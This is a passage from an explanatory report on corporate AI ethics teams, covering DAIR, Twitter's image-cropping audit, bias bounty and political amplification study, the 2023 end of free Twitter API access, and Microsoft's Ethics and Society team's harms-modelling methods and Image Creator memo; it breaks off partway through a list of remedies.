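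*What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 model cards, lists what Hugging Face provides for writing them: a web application, a guidebook, a course and instructions for reporting carbon emissions. It also found that model cards had a moderate effect on downloads, which gives developers a selfish reason to write them, as Mitchell and colleagues had hoped in 2018. But a popular model can still have a poor card, and tools that speed up the writing may leave less time for the reflection that Gebru wanted from datasheets.

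### The institute outside

Gebru launched the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (DAIR) on 2 December 2021, a year after her exit. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute On Anniversary of Ouster* (2021) describes it as a place for community-rooted research independent of the large technology companies. The non-profit Code for Science and Society hosted the institute, and its announcement, *The Distributed AI Research Institute joins CS&S*, names the scholars Safiya Noble and Ciira wa Maina as advisers.

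Foundations fund the institute. Desmond puts its early funding at $3.7 million, and MacArthur Foundation's *New Institute to Focus on Community Rooted AI Research* confirms that MacArthur contributed. The most recent grant with public terms, listed in Ford Foundation's *General Support* (2025), was $1.25 million for January 2025 to September 2026, or about $60,000 a month. That period has just ended. General support pays salaries without tying the institute to one project, but the institute has to win it again every year or two, and a group inside Google doesn't face that particular uncertainty.

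DAIR's subjects overlap only partly with the old team's. One is technology for languages that the big companies serve badly, which the MacArthur Foundation's *Building a More Equitable AI Design for Underrepresented Languages* covers. This work follows from the 2021 paper's criticism that the builders of large models ignored most of the world's languages, but DAIR also wants to help build alternatives. Another subject is the people who label data and moderate content. *Mental Health Support for Data Laborers*, a newsletter article from She Writes AI Community, describes how DAIR supported Kauna Malgwi, a clinical psychologist and former Facebook moderator who in 2025 published a proposal for therapy for data workers.

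Gebru still ran DAIR in August 2026, when Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) covered her and her book of that name. In June she had told Scientific American that AI research was "corporate-driven and sloppy" and that researchers neglected basic practices, including documentation (Satyanarayana, *Timnit Gebru*, 2026). By her assessment, then, datasheets and model cards have spread without changing how the field works.

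### What needed Google's systems

The critique of language models continued outside Google with little disruption. It relied on published studies, two of its authors were already at the University of Washington, and Bender was giving talks on it in 2022 without having to consult a Google manager. Gebru and Mitchell lost their positions among the people building Google's models, where they might have raised objections before a project was finished. Google's treatment of the paper makes it hard to judge how much those positions mattered.

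Internal auditing suffered more. Someone who downloads an open model from Hugging Face can do much of the testing stage and, if the model card is good, part of the artifact collection. That is more than Raji and colleagues expected of outsiders, who in 2020 mostly had only a system's outputs to work with. But nobody outside the company can interview a product's engineers, make them write missing documents, or help decide whether to launch. Comparing two versions of a tool, as was done with Perspective, also becomes difficult once the company withdraws the older one.

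The obvious next paper would have applied the auditing paper's five stages to a real product and reported what changed. At least two of the nine original authors, Gebru and Mitchell, could no longer write it, and their former colleagues would have needed permission from Google, which had blocked the language-model paper. Google may well audit its products this way today without publishing the results.

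## Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, 2022

In 2021 Twitter published several unflattering findings about its own products, whereas Google tried to stop its ethics researchers from publishing a critical paper. In 2022 Twitter laid off the team responsible for most of those findings. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the team, had joined when Twitter bought her AI risk-management start-up, about a year before Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* appeared in November 2021.

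Three projects from 2021 show the agenda: an audit of how Twitter cropped pictures, a public contest to find more faults in the cropping system, and a study of which politicians Twitter's feed favoured. A different research group at Twitter did the study, and Chowdhury's team was supposed to find out why the feed favoured those politicians.

### The cropping audit

From 2018 Twitter used a machine-learning model to crop pictures for the timeline. The model was trained on recordings of people's eye movements, and it gave every point in a picture a saliency score, which estimated how likely people were to look there. Twitter built the crop around the point with the highest score. In September 2020 users posted examples in which the crop had kept a white face and cut out a Black one.

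Twitter had already tested its image-cropping model for racial and gender bias. *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* reports that the company ran 200 trials for each pair of demographic groups and found none. With only 200 trials, chance alone can move the result by about seven percentage points either way, so a model with a four-point preference would usually have passed.

Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, ran a much larger version. The first two belonged to the ethics team and Mishra to another research team at Twitter. They proceeded as follows:

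1. They collected photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that records many people's gender and ethnicity, and sorted them into Black women, Black men, white women and white men.
2. For each of the six possible pairs of groups, they drew one photograph at random from each group and joined the two side by side.
3. They ran the model on the joined picture and noted which person had the highest-scoring point, since the crop would centre there.
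4. They repeated this 10,000 times for each pair.

A model that favored neither group would choose each one half the time, a standard fairness researchers call demographic parity. The margin of error was about one point.

| Comparison | How often the model chose the first group |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 58% |
| White and Black people | 54% |
| White women and Black women | 57% |
| White men and Black men | 52% |
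| White women and Black men | 63.5% |

The first four figures come from Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), which gives them as distances from 50%.

The cause was less clear. When Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately and compared the scores, the preference for women remained, but the preference for white men over Black men reversed and the preference for white women over Black women shrank. So the racial gap depended partly on what surrounded a face. Most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. Yee and colleagues called this explanation speculative, but it is consistent with an outsider's experiment of 92 trials on white backgrounds, in which the algorithm had favoured Black faces.

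The team also checked a complaint that the model cropped photographs to focus on women's bodies. In 100 photographs of each gender, no more than three crops missed the head, and those centered on things like the number on a sports jersey.

The team gave two reasons for removing the automatic crop. The first was that the model always chose the highest-scoring point. Even when two faces in a group photograph scored almost the same, it picked the same one every time, so everyone who posted the picture got the same crop. The team called this "argmax bias", after the mathematical term for choosing the option with the highest value. Choosing at random among the high-scoring points would reduce it. The second reason would apply even to a repaired model. A model that chose Black and white people equally often still couldn't distinguish a picture of software engineers from one of criminals, and the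 person posting the picture would still have no say in who was cropped out of the preview. The team compared five alternatives, including letting users choose the focal point, and preferred showing the whole picture wherever possible.

Twitter began testing uncropped pictures in March 2021 and released them to all users in May. The audit was only part of the reason for this change, although Gizmodo (2022) presented it as the cause. Twitter had already promised in October 2020 to rely less on the cropping model, a month before the team collected its photographs. The audit probably had more influence on whether Twitter fixed the cropping or dropped it.

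The team also published its code and the method for rebuilding the photograph collection, so this part of the agenda could continue without anyone at Twitter.

### The bias bounty

Many companies pay outsiders to report security flaws in their software through programs called bug bounties. In the summer of 2021, Chowdhury and Jutta Williams, the team's product lead, tried the same approach with bias (Tech Brew, 2021). Under Twitter's published rules (2021), anyone with an account at HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, could enter between 30 July and 6 August. Entrants received the saliency model and the cropping code and had to make their own case that the system did harm, using both measurements and argument. Four judges helped review the entries, and Twitter announced the winners at the DEF CON hacker convention on 8 August.

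Writing the scoring rules was the hardest part, according to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*. The rules had to be concrete enough to rank the entries while still allowing for harms that nobody at Twitter had thought of. Points varied by type of harm. The rules also distinguished between harms that could occur when an ordinary user posts an ordinary picture and harms that someone could cause deliberately with a specially made one, according to The Verge Today.

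| Prize | Finding |
|---|---|
| First, $3,500 | The model preferred slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more feminine versions of a face |
| Second, $1,000 | It rarely chose people with white hair; the entry also studied group photographs that included disabled people |
| Third, $500 | In memes it favoured English over Arabic script |
| Most innovative, $1,000 | It preferred emoji with lighter skin |
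| Most generalisable, $1,000 | Adding a simple border around a picture prevented the crop |

Twitter awarded $7,000 in prizes, according to HotHardware's *Twitter Image Crop Algorithm Shows Racial, Age And Body Type Biases*, and learned within about a week of faults involving age, body shape and language. The team's own audit had covered race and gender but not these.

The contest was limited to the automatic crop, which Twitter was already retiring, so the company risked little by letting outsiders attack it. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praised the experiment's openness but judged that it fell far short of dealing with the harm that biased algorithms do. The model that ranks posts would have been a more important target, but much harder to share with contestants, because it depends on what millions of users have read, liked and replied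 to.

Twitter concluded that the model had learned many of its biases from public eye-tracking data, which other companies also use. It planned to add the contest's scoring rules to its internal reviews of risky models. Just over a year later, it laid off the team that had written the rules.

### Which politicians the feed favoured

Until 2016 Twitter showed people the posts of the accounts they followed, newest first. It then introduced a feed in which machine-learning models rank posts by how likely each user is to like, share or reply to them. Twitter kept a random 1% of accounts on the old feed so its engineers could check whether ranking worked. With this control group, Twitter could also answer a political question that nobody outside the company could.

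Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared the control group with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked feed. The Conversation puts the two groups at 11.6 million and 46.5 million accounts, many of them inactive; the control group had nearly 2 million users a day. A post reached someone if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. The amplification of a set of posts on a given day is then

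(people reached in the ranked group ÷ (4 × people reached in the control group) − 1) × 100%.

The 4 is there because the ranked group is four times as large. Suppose a party's posts reach 500 people in the control group and 3,000 in the ranked group. Equal treatment would give 4 × 500 = 2,000 people in the ranked group, so the amplification is 3,000 ÷ 2,000 − 1, or 50%. (The full formula also adds 1 to each of the two counts, so that it never divides by zero.)

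The study measured amplification for 3,634 accounts of legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany, from April to mid-August 2020. In six of the seven countries, the ranked feed amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party more than its left-wing counterpart. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. In Germany the difference was not statistically significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate ones, contrary to a common belief about such feeds.

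When they compared individual politicians instead of whole parties, they found no link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because the party figure counts each reader once, however many of the party's politicians that reader sees. In a simplified case, a party has two politicians with separate audiences of 100 people each, and the ranked feed doubles each audience to 200. If the larger audiences don't overlap, the party's reach goes from 200 to 400, an amplification of 100%. If the feed shows both politicians to the same 200 people, the party's reach stays at 200 and its amplification is zero.

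The results for news were weaker. Using AllSides' political ratings, the study found that the feed amplified the partisan right slightly more than the partisan left. Using Ad Fontes' ratings, the main difference was that the feed amplified the partisan left less than everyone else. Huszár and colleagues took this as a warning that such findings depend on who does the labelling.

Their experiment had other limits:

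- People in the control group still saw posts that users of the ranked feed had chosen to share, so the two groups influenced each other. Huszár and colleagues expected this to make the measured effects smaller than the real ones.
- Twitter had used the differences between these two groups to improve its ranking, so the experiment had shaped the feed it was measuring.
- People in the ranked group could switch back to the newest posts first for a while.

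The experiment also could not explain the result. *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?* (2021), from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, offered one possible explanation. Conservative politicians were "ratioed" more often (their posts drew an unusual number of replies, many of them hostile), and a feed that predicts engagement may rank such posts higher. In a blog post quoted by SlashGear, Twitter said that it needed "further root cause analysis" before deciding what to change. Chowdhury said that her team would do this analysis, according to Engadget's *Twitter says its algorithms amplify the 'political right'*.

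Twitter handled the study by Huszár and colleagues very differently from how Google handled the "stochastic parrots" paper. Twitter's policy, investor-relations, legal and communications staff all had to approve the study, and Huszár and colleagues wrote that none of them asked for changes at that stage. The researchers knew of no paper that Twitter had ever refused. Earlier comments from within the company had improved the study. The policy team objected to covering only America and Britain, and several teams doubted the first set of news ratings. *PNAS* published the study in December 2021.

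### The takeover and the layoffs

Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in late October 2022. Chowdhury told Wired, in remarks that Analytics Insight repeated, that the pending sale had put the team's work on hold and that managers had told her group "not to rock the boat". Other staff hurried to publish what they had. One of six former employees who spoke to Wired said they wanted to "stick a flag in the ground" before the sale closed, according to Business Insider, and the team published work on bias in moderation three weeks before the takeover. Some of the team's last papers therefore came from a rush to publish, and a count of its 2022 output would overstate the health of its research agenda.

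The layoffs reached the team on the evening of 3 November, and its members announced them the next day. (Fortune (2023) dates the cut to some days before the mass layoffs, but the members' posts support the later date.) Kristian Lum, a researcher on the team, wrote that Twitter had let go everyone on the team but one person. She described relief, pride, and sadness about what they "could and would have accomplished".

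Former members named three lines of work that were under way:

- Political bias. Chowdhury said that new research could help Twitter and other networks avoid unfairly penalising particular viewpoints, as ForkLog reported. Musk had himself complained of unfair treatment of this kind. The ethics team had a reputation for being political, which Chowdhury disputed.
- Amplification. This included the unanswered question of why the feed favoured right-wing parties. Huszár and colleagues had also started on abusive posts and had written down hypotheses about misinformation, but set these aside in June 2020 because they had better data on politicians.
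- Users' choice of algorithm. Williams told Platformer that she doubted Twitter could go straight to a marketplace of rival ranking systems. She wanted to start with controls that let people say, for instance, how much profanity they would tolerate, and have the existing system take account of the answer.

The last of these ideas continued outside the company in Bluesky, a separate social network whose users can choose among feeds that other people have built. Bluesky grew out of a project Twitter funded to decentralise its network, not out of the ethics team's work.

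### Bounties without Twitter

Chowdhury continued the bias bounty work after leaving Twitter. She became a Responsible AI fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and co-founded Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI systems. In 2023 it helped run a large red-teaming event at DEF CON, where members of the public tried to make language models produce false, biased or otherwise harmful answers. Humane Intelligence later announced ten bias bounties over a year, with support from Google's charitable arm. The first offered $10,000 in prizes, more than Twitter's whole contest. Entrants had to use data from the DEF CON event to predict whether a prompt would lead a language model into an error, a biased answer or misdirection.

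Later contests kept the method of Twitter's bounty but applied it to different systems. Twitter had given outsiders a model to examine that it had been running on its users' pictures. The later contests cover chatbots, which outsiders can question freely, and don't cover the ranking of social-media posts.

The amplification study was harder to continue outside Twitter, even though several of its authors had ties elsewhere. Huszár also worked at Cambridge, Moritz Hardt of Berkeley had been a paid consultant, and another author had moved to DeepMind by the time the study appeared. They presumably know how to repeat it, but they lack the control group. Future access to the data behind the published results was also uncertain, because Huszár and colleagues offered it by email on request, and both contact addresses in the 2021 version were at twitter.com.

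### Published code and the missing experiment

Musk had promised to make Twitter's algorithm public, and in March 2023 the company released much of the code that selects and ranks posts. It withheld the trained models and their training data. In January 2026 the company, now called X, released code for a newer system. That system uses a model derived from Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's AI company, to predict how each user will respond to each post.

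Such code helps explain how a feed of this type ranks posts. The feed multiplies the probability of each response to a post by a weight and adds up the results. With invented weights of 1 for a like and 10 for a reply, a post with an 8% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18. A post with a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.32 and appears higher. Anyone who knows the weights can see that posts that provoke people have an advantage, which makes the CSMaP explanation more plausible.

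But the 8% and the 3% come from a trained model and the user's own history, so the code alone can't supply either. A reader of the code might also find nothing about politics. Huszár and colleagues described the information used in the 2020 ranking, such as a post's topic, whether it had a picture, and how the reader had dealt with its author before, and it did not include a party label. The feed still amplified Canada's Conservatives almost four times as much as its Liberals. That difference arose from the behaviour of millions of people using the system, so researchers have to measure it in the running system.

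Releasing the trained models as well would be of limited help. Researchers could then score posts for imaginary users, but they would still need to know whom real users follow and how they respond when the feed changes. Politicians also respond, by learning which posts do well and writing more of them. A randomised experiment captures these responses, at least in part, because it compares real people who were randomly assigned different feeds. Outsiders can recruit volunteers, but they can't repeat what Twitter did in 2016, when it began keeping a random 1% of users worldwide off the ranked feed.

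Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs exactly the code it published, or that nobody has added an exception. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared volunteers' ranked and chronological timelines and found that ranking amplified Musk's account far more than any other. Platformer had alleged that Twitter was boosting the account artificially, which Musk denied. Reading a later code release wouldn't settle that dispute, but staff with a control group could check ranking's effect on any account on any day.

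The 2021 experiment did not establish why the right did better, and part of the answer would be in the code. The ethics team had access to both the experiment and the code, so it could in principle have changed one weight for a random set of users and measured whether the gap between the parties narrowed. X may still be able to do this if it has kept the control group, but it appears to have published no such measurement since the layoffs.

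## The end of free research access to Twitter's data, 2023

In February 2023, three months after laying off its machine-learning ethics team, Twitter announced that it would end free access to its data. Thousands of outsiders relied on that access, though most had no connection with the ethics team and did not study algorithms. They were still the people outside the company most likely to take up the team's unfinished questions, and they now had much less to work with.

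### What the free tier allowed

An application programming interface, or API, is a software "middleman" (Allem, 2023) that lets one program request data from another. A researcher could write a short program to request, for example, every public Twitter post about a flood in a given week, and receive thousands of posts ready for analysis. Twitter opened its first API in September 2006, when the company was six months old.

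In January 2021 Twitter added a free tier for academics. According to *Enabling the future of academic research with the Twitter API* (Tornes, 2021), researchers could now search the full archive of public posts, previously open only to paying customers, and collect up to 10 million posts a month, 20 times the standard limit. Applicants had to be at least master's students at a university, describe their project and promise not to use the data commercially. Undergraduates, independent researchers and non-profits did not qualify.

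*This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) tested Twitter's academic tier and found that it returned almost complete sets of posts for a wide variety of search terms. The main gaps were posts and accounts that had since disappeared from the platform.

Twitter also sold researchers a feed called the Decahose, a random 10% of all posts, delivered as people published them. A keyword search finds posts about a subject, but only a random sample shows how common the subject is. If 1% of the posts in the Decahose contain a certain slur, then about 1% of all posts do.

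Neither service showed what had appeared in anyone's feed. An outsider could count how often conservative politicians posted, but not how many people saw those posts because of the ranking. Even when the data were free, outsiders could not have carried out Twitter's own study of political amplification, which relied on a control group inside the company.

### The new prices

Twitter published its new prices on 29 March 2023. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which defends the right to study technology companies, responded with an open letter. Nieman Lab reprinted it in *Among all of his mistakes, don’t forget Elon Musk is singlehandedly crushing* (2023). Most of the figures below come from that letter.

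| Access | Price per month | Posts per month |
|---|---|---|
| Academic tier, until 2023 | Free | 10 million |
| Decahose, until 2023 | Free or a few hundred dollars | About 1 billion, chosen at random |
| Basic, from 2023 | $100 | 10,000 |
| Enterprise, from 2023 | $42,000 to $210,000 | About 200 million at the highest price |

Twitter's announcement put the free academic tier's limit at 10 million posts, but Nieman Lab put it at 100 million. By either count, the Basic tier offered a tiny fraction of what academics had received for free. Under the old prices, the most expensive tier had cost $2,899 a month, according to Social Media Today.

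With 10,000 posts a month, a researcher following the 535 members of the US Congress could collect about 19 posts from each. Measuring how common something is would be even harder. Suppose one post in 1,000 is antisemitic (an invented rate) and the researcher manages to draw the 10,000 posts at random. About 10 will be antisemitic. If antisemitism then rises by 61%, the jump that CJR's *Q&A* (2023) cites for the two weeks after Musk bought Twitter, the next sample will contain about 16, but chance alone often produces a difference of that size between two such samples. In the Decahose, the count would have risen from about 1 million to 1.6 million.

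Musk wrote that scammers running bots were abusing the free API and that a fee of about $100 with an identity check would "clean things up greatly". A former employee told Reuters that another reason was the urgent need for revenue after the takeover. Musk had also laid off people who worked on the research tools.

By May, Twitter was telling academics to delete the data they had already collected unless they signed up at $42,000 a month, as 9to5Mac's *Delete Twitter data, or pay $42K/month, company tells academics* (2023) reported. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* had recommended collecting posts afresh for each study instead of keeping private archives, because that made it easier to follow Twitter's rules on deleted posts. Careful researchers who had taken this advice were especially affected, because they had no archives to use when the API closed.

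### How many studies stopped

Before the closure, researchers who answered a questionnaire from the Coalition predicted that losing free access would put more than 250 projects at risk, along with at least 76 long-term efforts, such as dashboards and software that other people used. In September 2023, at the request of Reuters, the Coalition asked researchers what had happened.

Dang, who reported the results for Reuters, gives these figures from 167 respondents:

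- 30 projects cancelled
- 47 stalled
- 27 moved to another platform
- 47 still going, though some of these researchers expected trouble collecting fresh data

Of the 151 projects, 104 had stopped or changed platform, and about half had stopped altogether. Most respondents who had cancelled or paused a study blamed the API changes. One stalled project was about child safety on X, as Twitter was by then called. The changes also disrupted Botometer, a public tool from Indiana University for detecting automated accounts, which Musk had cited when arguing about the number of bots on Twitter.

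The survey can't show what share of all Twitter research ended. The Coalition, which had campaigned against the change, emailed the survey to its own members and several academic mailing lists. People whose work had collapsed had more reason to reply than people who no longer used Twitter data or had found a replacement for it. The totals also count each cancelled project as one, whether it was a doctoral student's half-formed plan or a programme that had run for ten years.

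In the survey, 104 of the 167 respondents told the Coalition that possible legal action was a concern. Bruns (2024), summarising a conference talk by Megan Brown on the results in *The Closure of the Twitter Academic API*, wrote that over half of researchers had cancelled projects for fear of a lawsuit. That can't be right if respondents cancelled only 30 projects for any reason.

Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues searched eight databases for studies that used Twitter data. The October 2025 revision of their paper, *RIP Twitter API* (2024), counts 33,306 studies between 2006 and 2024, with 610,738 citations. The number of studies had typically grown by about 25% a year. According to the paper's yearly figures, it grew by 0.6% in 2023 and fell by 13% in 2024.

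The size of this loss depends on how many studies there would have been otherwise. If the number in 2022 is set at 100, the number in 2024 was about 88. That is a shortfall of 12% if the number would otherwise have stayed level, and 44% if it would have grown by 25% a year, to 156. But 25% is a median over many years, including early ones when a few extra papers made a large percentage increase, and growth would probably have slowed anyway in a field that already produced thousands of studies a year.

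The count may understate the damage, because much of the 2024 research probably used data from before the closure, as Murtfeldt and colleagues point out, so later years should look worse. It may also overstate the damage, because databases take time to add recent papers and the pandemic had inflated the earlier numbers. *A systematic review of social science studies analyzing social media data, 2010-2024*, which covers 59 journals, also shows a decline between 2022 and 2024, mostly in studies of Twitter and Facebook. But in that review, the use of Twitter data peaked around the 2020 election and the pandemic, so a fall was likely once those subjects had passed. A fall that began as early as 2022 also can't be entirely due to a decision Twitter made in 2023.

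Some of the research moved to other platforms. Among the researchers in the Coalition's survey who planned to switch, Reddit was by far the most popular choice, followed by TikTok and YouTube, according to CJR. Bruns reports that Brown saw this as partly welcome. Half of the social-media papers in the 59 journals used data from Twitter, which only about a fifth of Americans use. Only 17% used data from YouTube, which more than four-fifths of Americans use. The shift may benefit social science as a whole, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know how X treats its users.

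### The risk of a lawsuit

The obvious substitute for an API is scraping, in which a program opens web pages and copies their contents, but X's terms of service forbid it. In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that had published several reports accusing the company of failing to act on hateful posts. X claimed, among other things, that CCDH had broken these terms by scraping.

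A federal judge in California dismissed the suit on 25 March 2024. The Knight First Amendment Institute and civil-liberties groups had argued in a brief that a company should not be able to use a contract claim to punish criticism, or to recover damages for harm caused only by the criticism. X appealed, and the appeals court heard the case on 30 September 2026. The judges seemed sceptical, according to *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* (Atkins, 2026). One questioned X's claim for damages, and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information. The court had not ruled by early October.

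X also lost a scraping case in May 2024, partly on copyright grounds (Techdirt, *Musk’s ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit*, 2024). Neither result makes scraping X safe. The CCDH ruling concerned what X could claim from a critic, so the company can still close a researcher's accounts or block their scraper.

Lawsuits are expensive even for defendants who win. Media Matters for America, a left-leaning watchdog that X has sued in several countries, says it has spent millions of dollars on the fight. In December 2025 an appeals court lifted an order that had stopped X from pursuing the group in Ireland and Singapore (Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025)). A university department can't plan for costs like that. One researcher in the Coalition's survey, who was studying how people on X discuss rape, moved the project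 to another platform because of the legal risk and because data collected without the API might not be scientifically valid.

### Audits without the API

Researchers have continued to audit X's feed with methods that don't require the free tier or the company's consent, and some of their work is more ambitious than anything Twitter's own staff published.

The simplest method uses automated test accounts, often called sock puppets. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, ran 120 of them for six weeks around the 2024 US presidential election and recorded what X recommended from accounts they did not follow. Left-leaning and right-leaning test accounts both saw more from their own side and less from the other. New accounts with no political history had feeds that leaned right. X also disproportionately recommended posts from a few very popular accounts.

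Because researchers control everything a test account does, they can attribute a difference between two feeds to the one thing that differs between the accounts. But test accounts have no friends or habits, so researchers can learn little from 120 of them about the average real person's feed. The method also breaks X's rules on automation, which exposes researchers to the legal risk just described.

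Researchers can use browser extensions to run experiments with real users. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 users of X for a ten-day experiment during the 2024 campaign. Their extension intercepted posts as they reached the user's browser, used a language model to identify those that expressed hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes, and moved them up or down the feed. Seeing fewer of these posts made participants feel warmer towards the opposing party, and seeing more made them feel colder, by more than 2 points on a 100-point scale. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans.

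Twitter's ethics team could have run this experiment, but outsiders have now shown that it can be done without the company's help. The extension shows what would happen if X ranked posts differently, whereas the amplification study by Huszár and colleagues measured what Twitter's existing ranking did. The extension can only rearrange posts that X has already selected, and it doesn't reach people who use the phone app.

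The third method pays people to change a setting. X lets users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to one or the other for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more active on X and more conservative on some questions, such as policy priorities and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Moving in the other direction had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching to the chronological feed. Neither change significantly affected which party people identified with.

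The 2026 study by Gauthier and colleagues comes closest to replacing Twitter's lost experiment. Like Twitter's amplification study, it found that the ranked feed favoured conservative content, and it also measured opinions, which Twitter's study did not. It was much smaller and slower than Twitter's permanent control group. Its results describe the feed in 2023, and X has since replaced its ranking system. The study also depended on X offering a chronological feed, which X could stop doing at any time.

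With all three methods, researchers see the feed from the user's side. They can't measure the total audience for a given politician's posts across the platform, or change one ranking weight while keeping the others fixed, so outsiders still can't answer the ethics team's open question of why the right did better.

### Access under European law

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's 2022 law on online platforms, entitles researchers to data that Twitter used to give away voluntarily. Article 40 applies to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and provides two routes to their data. A platform must let qualified researchers, including those at non-profits, access data that are already public, such as posts and like counts. For data that aren't public, a researcher applies to a national regulator, which vets the project and can order the platform to provide the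 data it needs. Detailed rules for this second route took effect in October 2025.

In principle an outsider could use it to ask X how many people saw each politician's posts in each feed, which is the information the 2021 study used. But the research has to concern "systemic risks" within the EU, so a study of an American election might not qualify. The regulator also can't order X to run a new experiment for a researcher, so if X no longer keeps a control group, it may have little data to provide.

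X has resisted giving researchers access even to public data. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, fined X €120 million for three breaches. Two concerned its paid blue checkmarks and its public record of advertisements, and the third was failing to give researchers access to public data. The Commission blamed that failure on X's ban on scraping and on further restrictions, according to Proto Thema's *To Χ ασκεί έφεση κατά του προστίμου των 120 εκατομμυρίων ευρώ*, a Greek news report.

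X appealed to the EU's General Court in February 2026, calling the investigation "incomplete and superficial" and accusing the Commission of "prosecutorial bias" (Newsmax's *Musk's X Challenges EU Fine in First DSA Court Appeal*, 2026). The appeal was the first against a fine under the Act, so the judgment will affect what researchers can demand from other platforms. On 24 September the US government asked to join the case on X's side (US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). The Commission replied the next day that it was ready to defend its decision in court (Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

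The appeal is still pending, and under EU law it doesn't by itself suspend the decision. Researchers therefore have a right to X's public data, though the company is contesting that right. They also face difficulties beyond X. Tech Policy Press described a later survey of 91 independent technology researchers on six continents. Six in ten said they struggled to get the basic data their work required, and nearly nine in ten named funding as their biggest challenge.

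The Commission has opened a separate investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems, and can require X to produce internal documents and data, including any unpublished tests of the feed that it has run since 2022.

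## Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, 2023

Outsiders could continue some of the Twitter team's work because Twitter had published its results and some of its code. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, by contrast, mostly advised colleagues in private. The public knows about its work largely through a toolkit it posted online and a memo about one product, which Platformer quoted in March 2023.

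### From principles to design

Microsoft has six principles for AI: fairness, privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency, inclusion, and accountability. They leave many design questions open. The inclusion principle, for instance, doesn't specify how well a dictation program has to understand people who stammer before Microsoft can sell it. The team's job was to settle such questions, but Microsoft does not seem to have published the rules the team wrote.

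The team's methods are better known. Its leader introduced them in Microsoft's *Responsible innovation*, an essay for designers, and argued there that ethics is a design problem even though traditional design schools don't teach it. One method is a card game called Judgment Call. Ballard, Chappell and Kennedy (2019), in *Judgment Call the Game*, presented it at a conference on interactive systems. A session runs as follows, according to UXP2's *Judgment Call The Game*, an entry in an online collection of methods for designers:

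1. The players choose a product they are working on, or invent one.
2. They list the people it affects, including those who never use it and those it excludes.
3. Each player draws a card for one of these people, a card for an ethical principle and a card with a rating. A wild card from the start of the game determines one more.
4. Each player writes a review of the product as that person, giving it that rating.
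5. The players share their reviews and discuss them.

Suppose the product is a doorbell camera that recognises faces. A player who draws "neighbour", "privacy" and the lowest rating might write as a woman whose every visit ends up in someone else's records. A player who draws a low rating has to write a bad review, which helps in a meeting where nobody wants to criticise a colleague's project. But Microsoft's own staff imagine the reviews, and the team's leader warned that the game can't replace user research. There is also no card for an objection that fits none of the six principles, such as that nobody needs the product.

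Harms modelling is more systematic. It is based on threat modelling, in which software engineers look for ways an attacker could break into a system. A product team lists everyone its product affects and considers four kinds of harm: injury, denial of important services, infringement of human rights, and damage to democracy and society. The team then completes sentences for four situations set out in Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm*. The examples here are invented.

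| Situation | What the team has to imagine | Doorbell camera |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The feature does its job and still harms someone | It logs every caller, and a neighbour loses her privacy |
| Unintended use | Someone uses the feature for another purpose | An employer uses the log to dock a cleaner's pay |
| System error | The feature fails | It mistakes a visitor for a known burglar, and the police question him |
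| Misuse | Someone sets out to do harm | A stalker learns from the log when a woman is alone |

The team rates each harm on measures such as severity, scale, probability and frequency. These ratings are qualitative judgements, so they can't by themselves determine whether a product should launch.

The third method, Community Jury, brings in the people a product would affect. They question the product's makers and deliberate with them under a neutral moderator, for one and a half to three hours or longer. Community Jury was the only one of the three methods that relied on outsiders' own views.

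### The Image Creator memo

In 2022 the team examined Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E 2 model to generate pictures from text. Testers entered only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or sculpture. According to the memo, the results were "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". Anyone could therefore imitate a living artist in seconds, and the artist might lose income.

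Platformer doesn't report how many artists the testers tried or who judged the resemblance, so the test shows what the tool could do but gives little evidence of how often it did it. The memo also warned that complaints from artists would damage Microsoft's brand, and called the risk "real and significant enough to require redress".

The team also worried that few artists had probably agreed to let developers train a model on their work, and that OpenAI had just changed its terms to give users full ownership of the images they made. If a generator reproduced an existing work, the team argued, it was "ethically suspect" to treat the person who typed the prompt as the owner. Soon afterwards, in February 2023, Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes a competing image generator, alleging that it had trained on more than 12 million Getty pictures without permission.

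The team's list of remedies included two for artists:

- Block prompts that contain the names of living artists.
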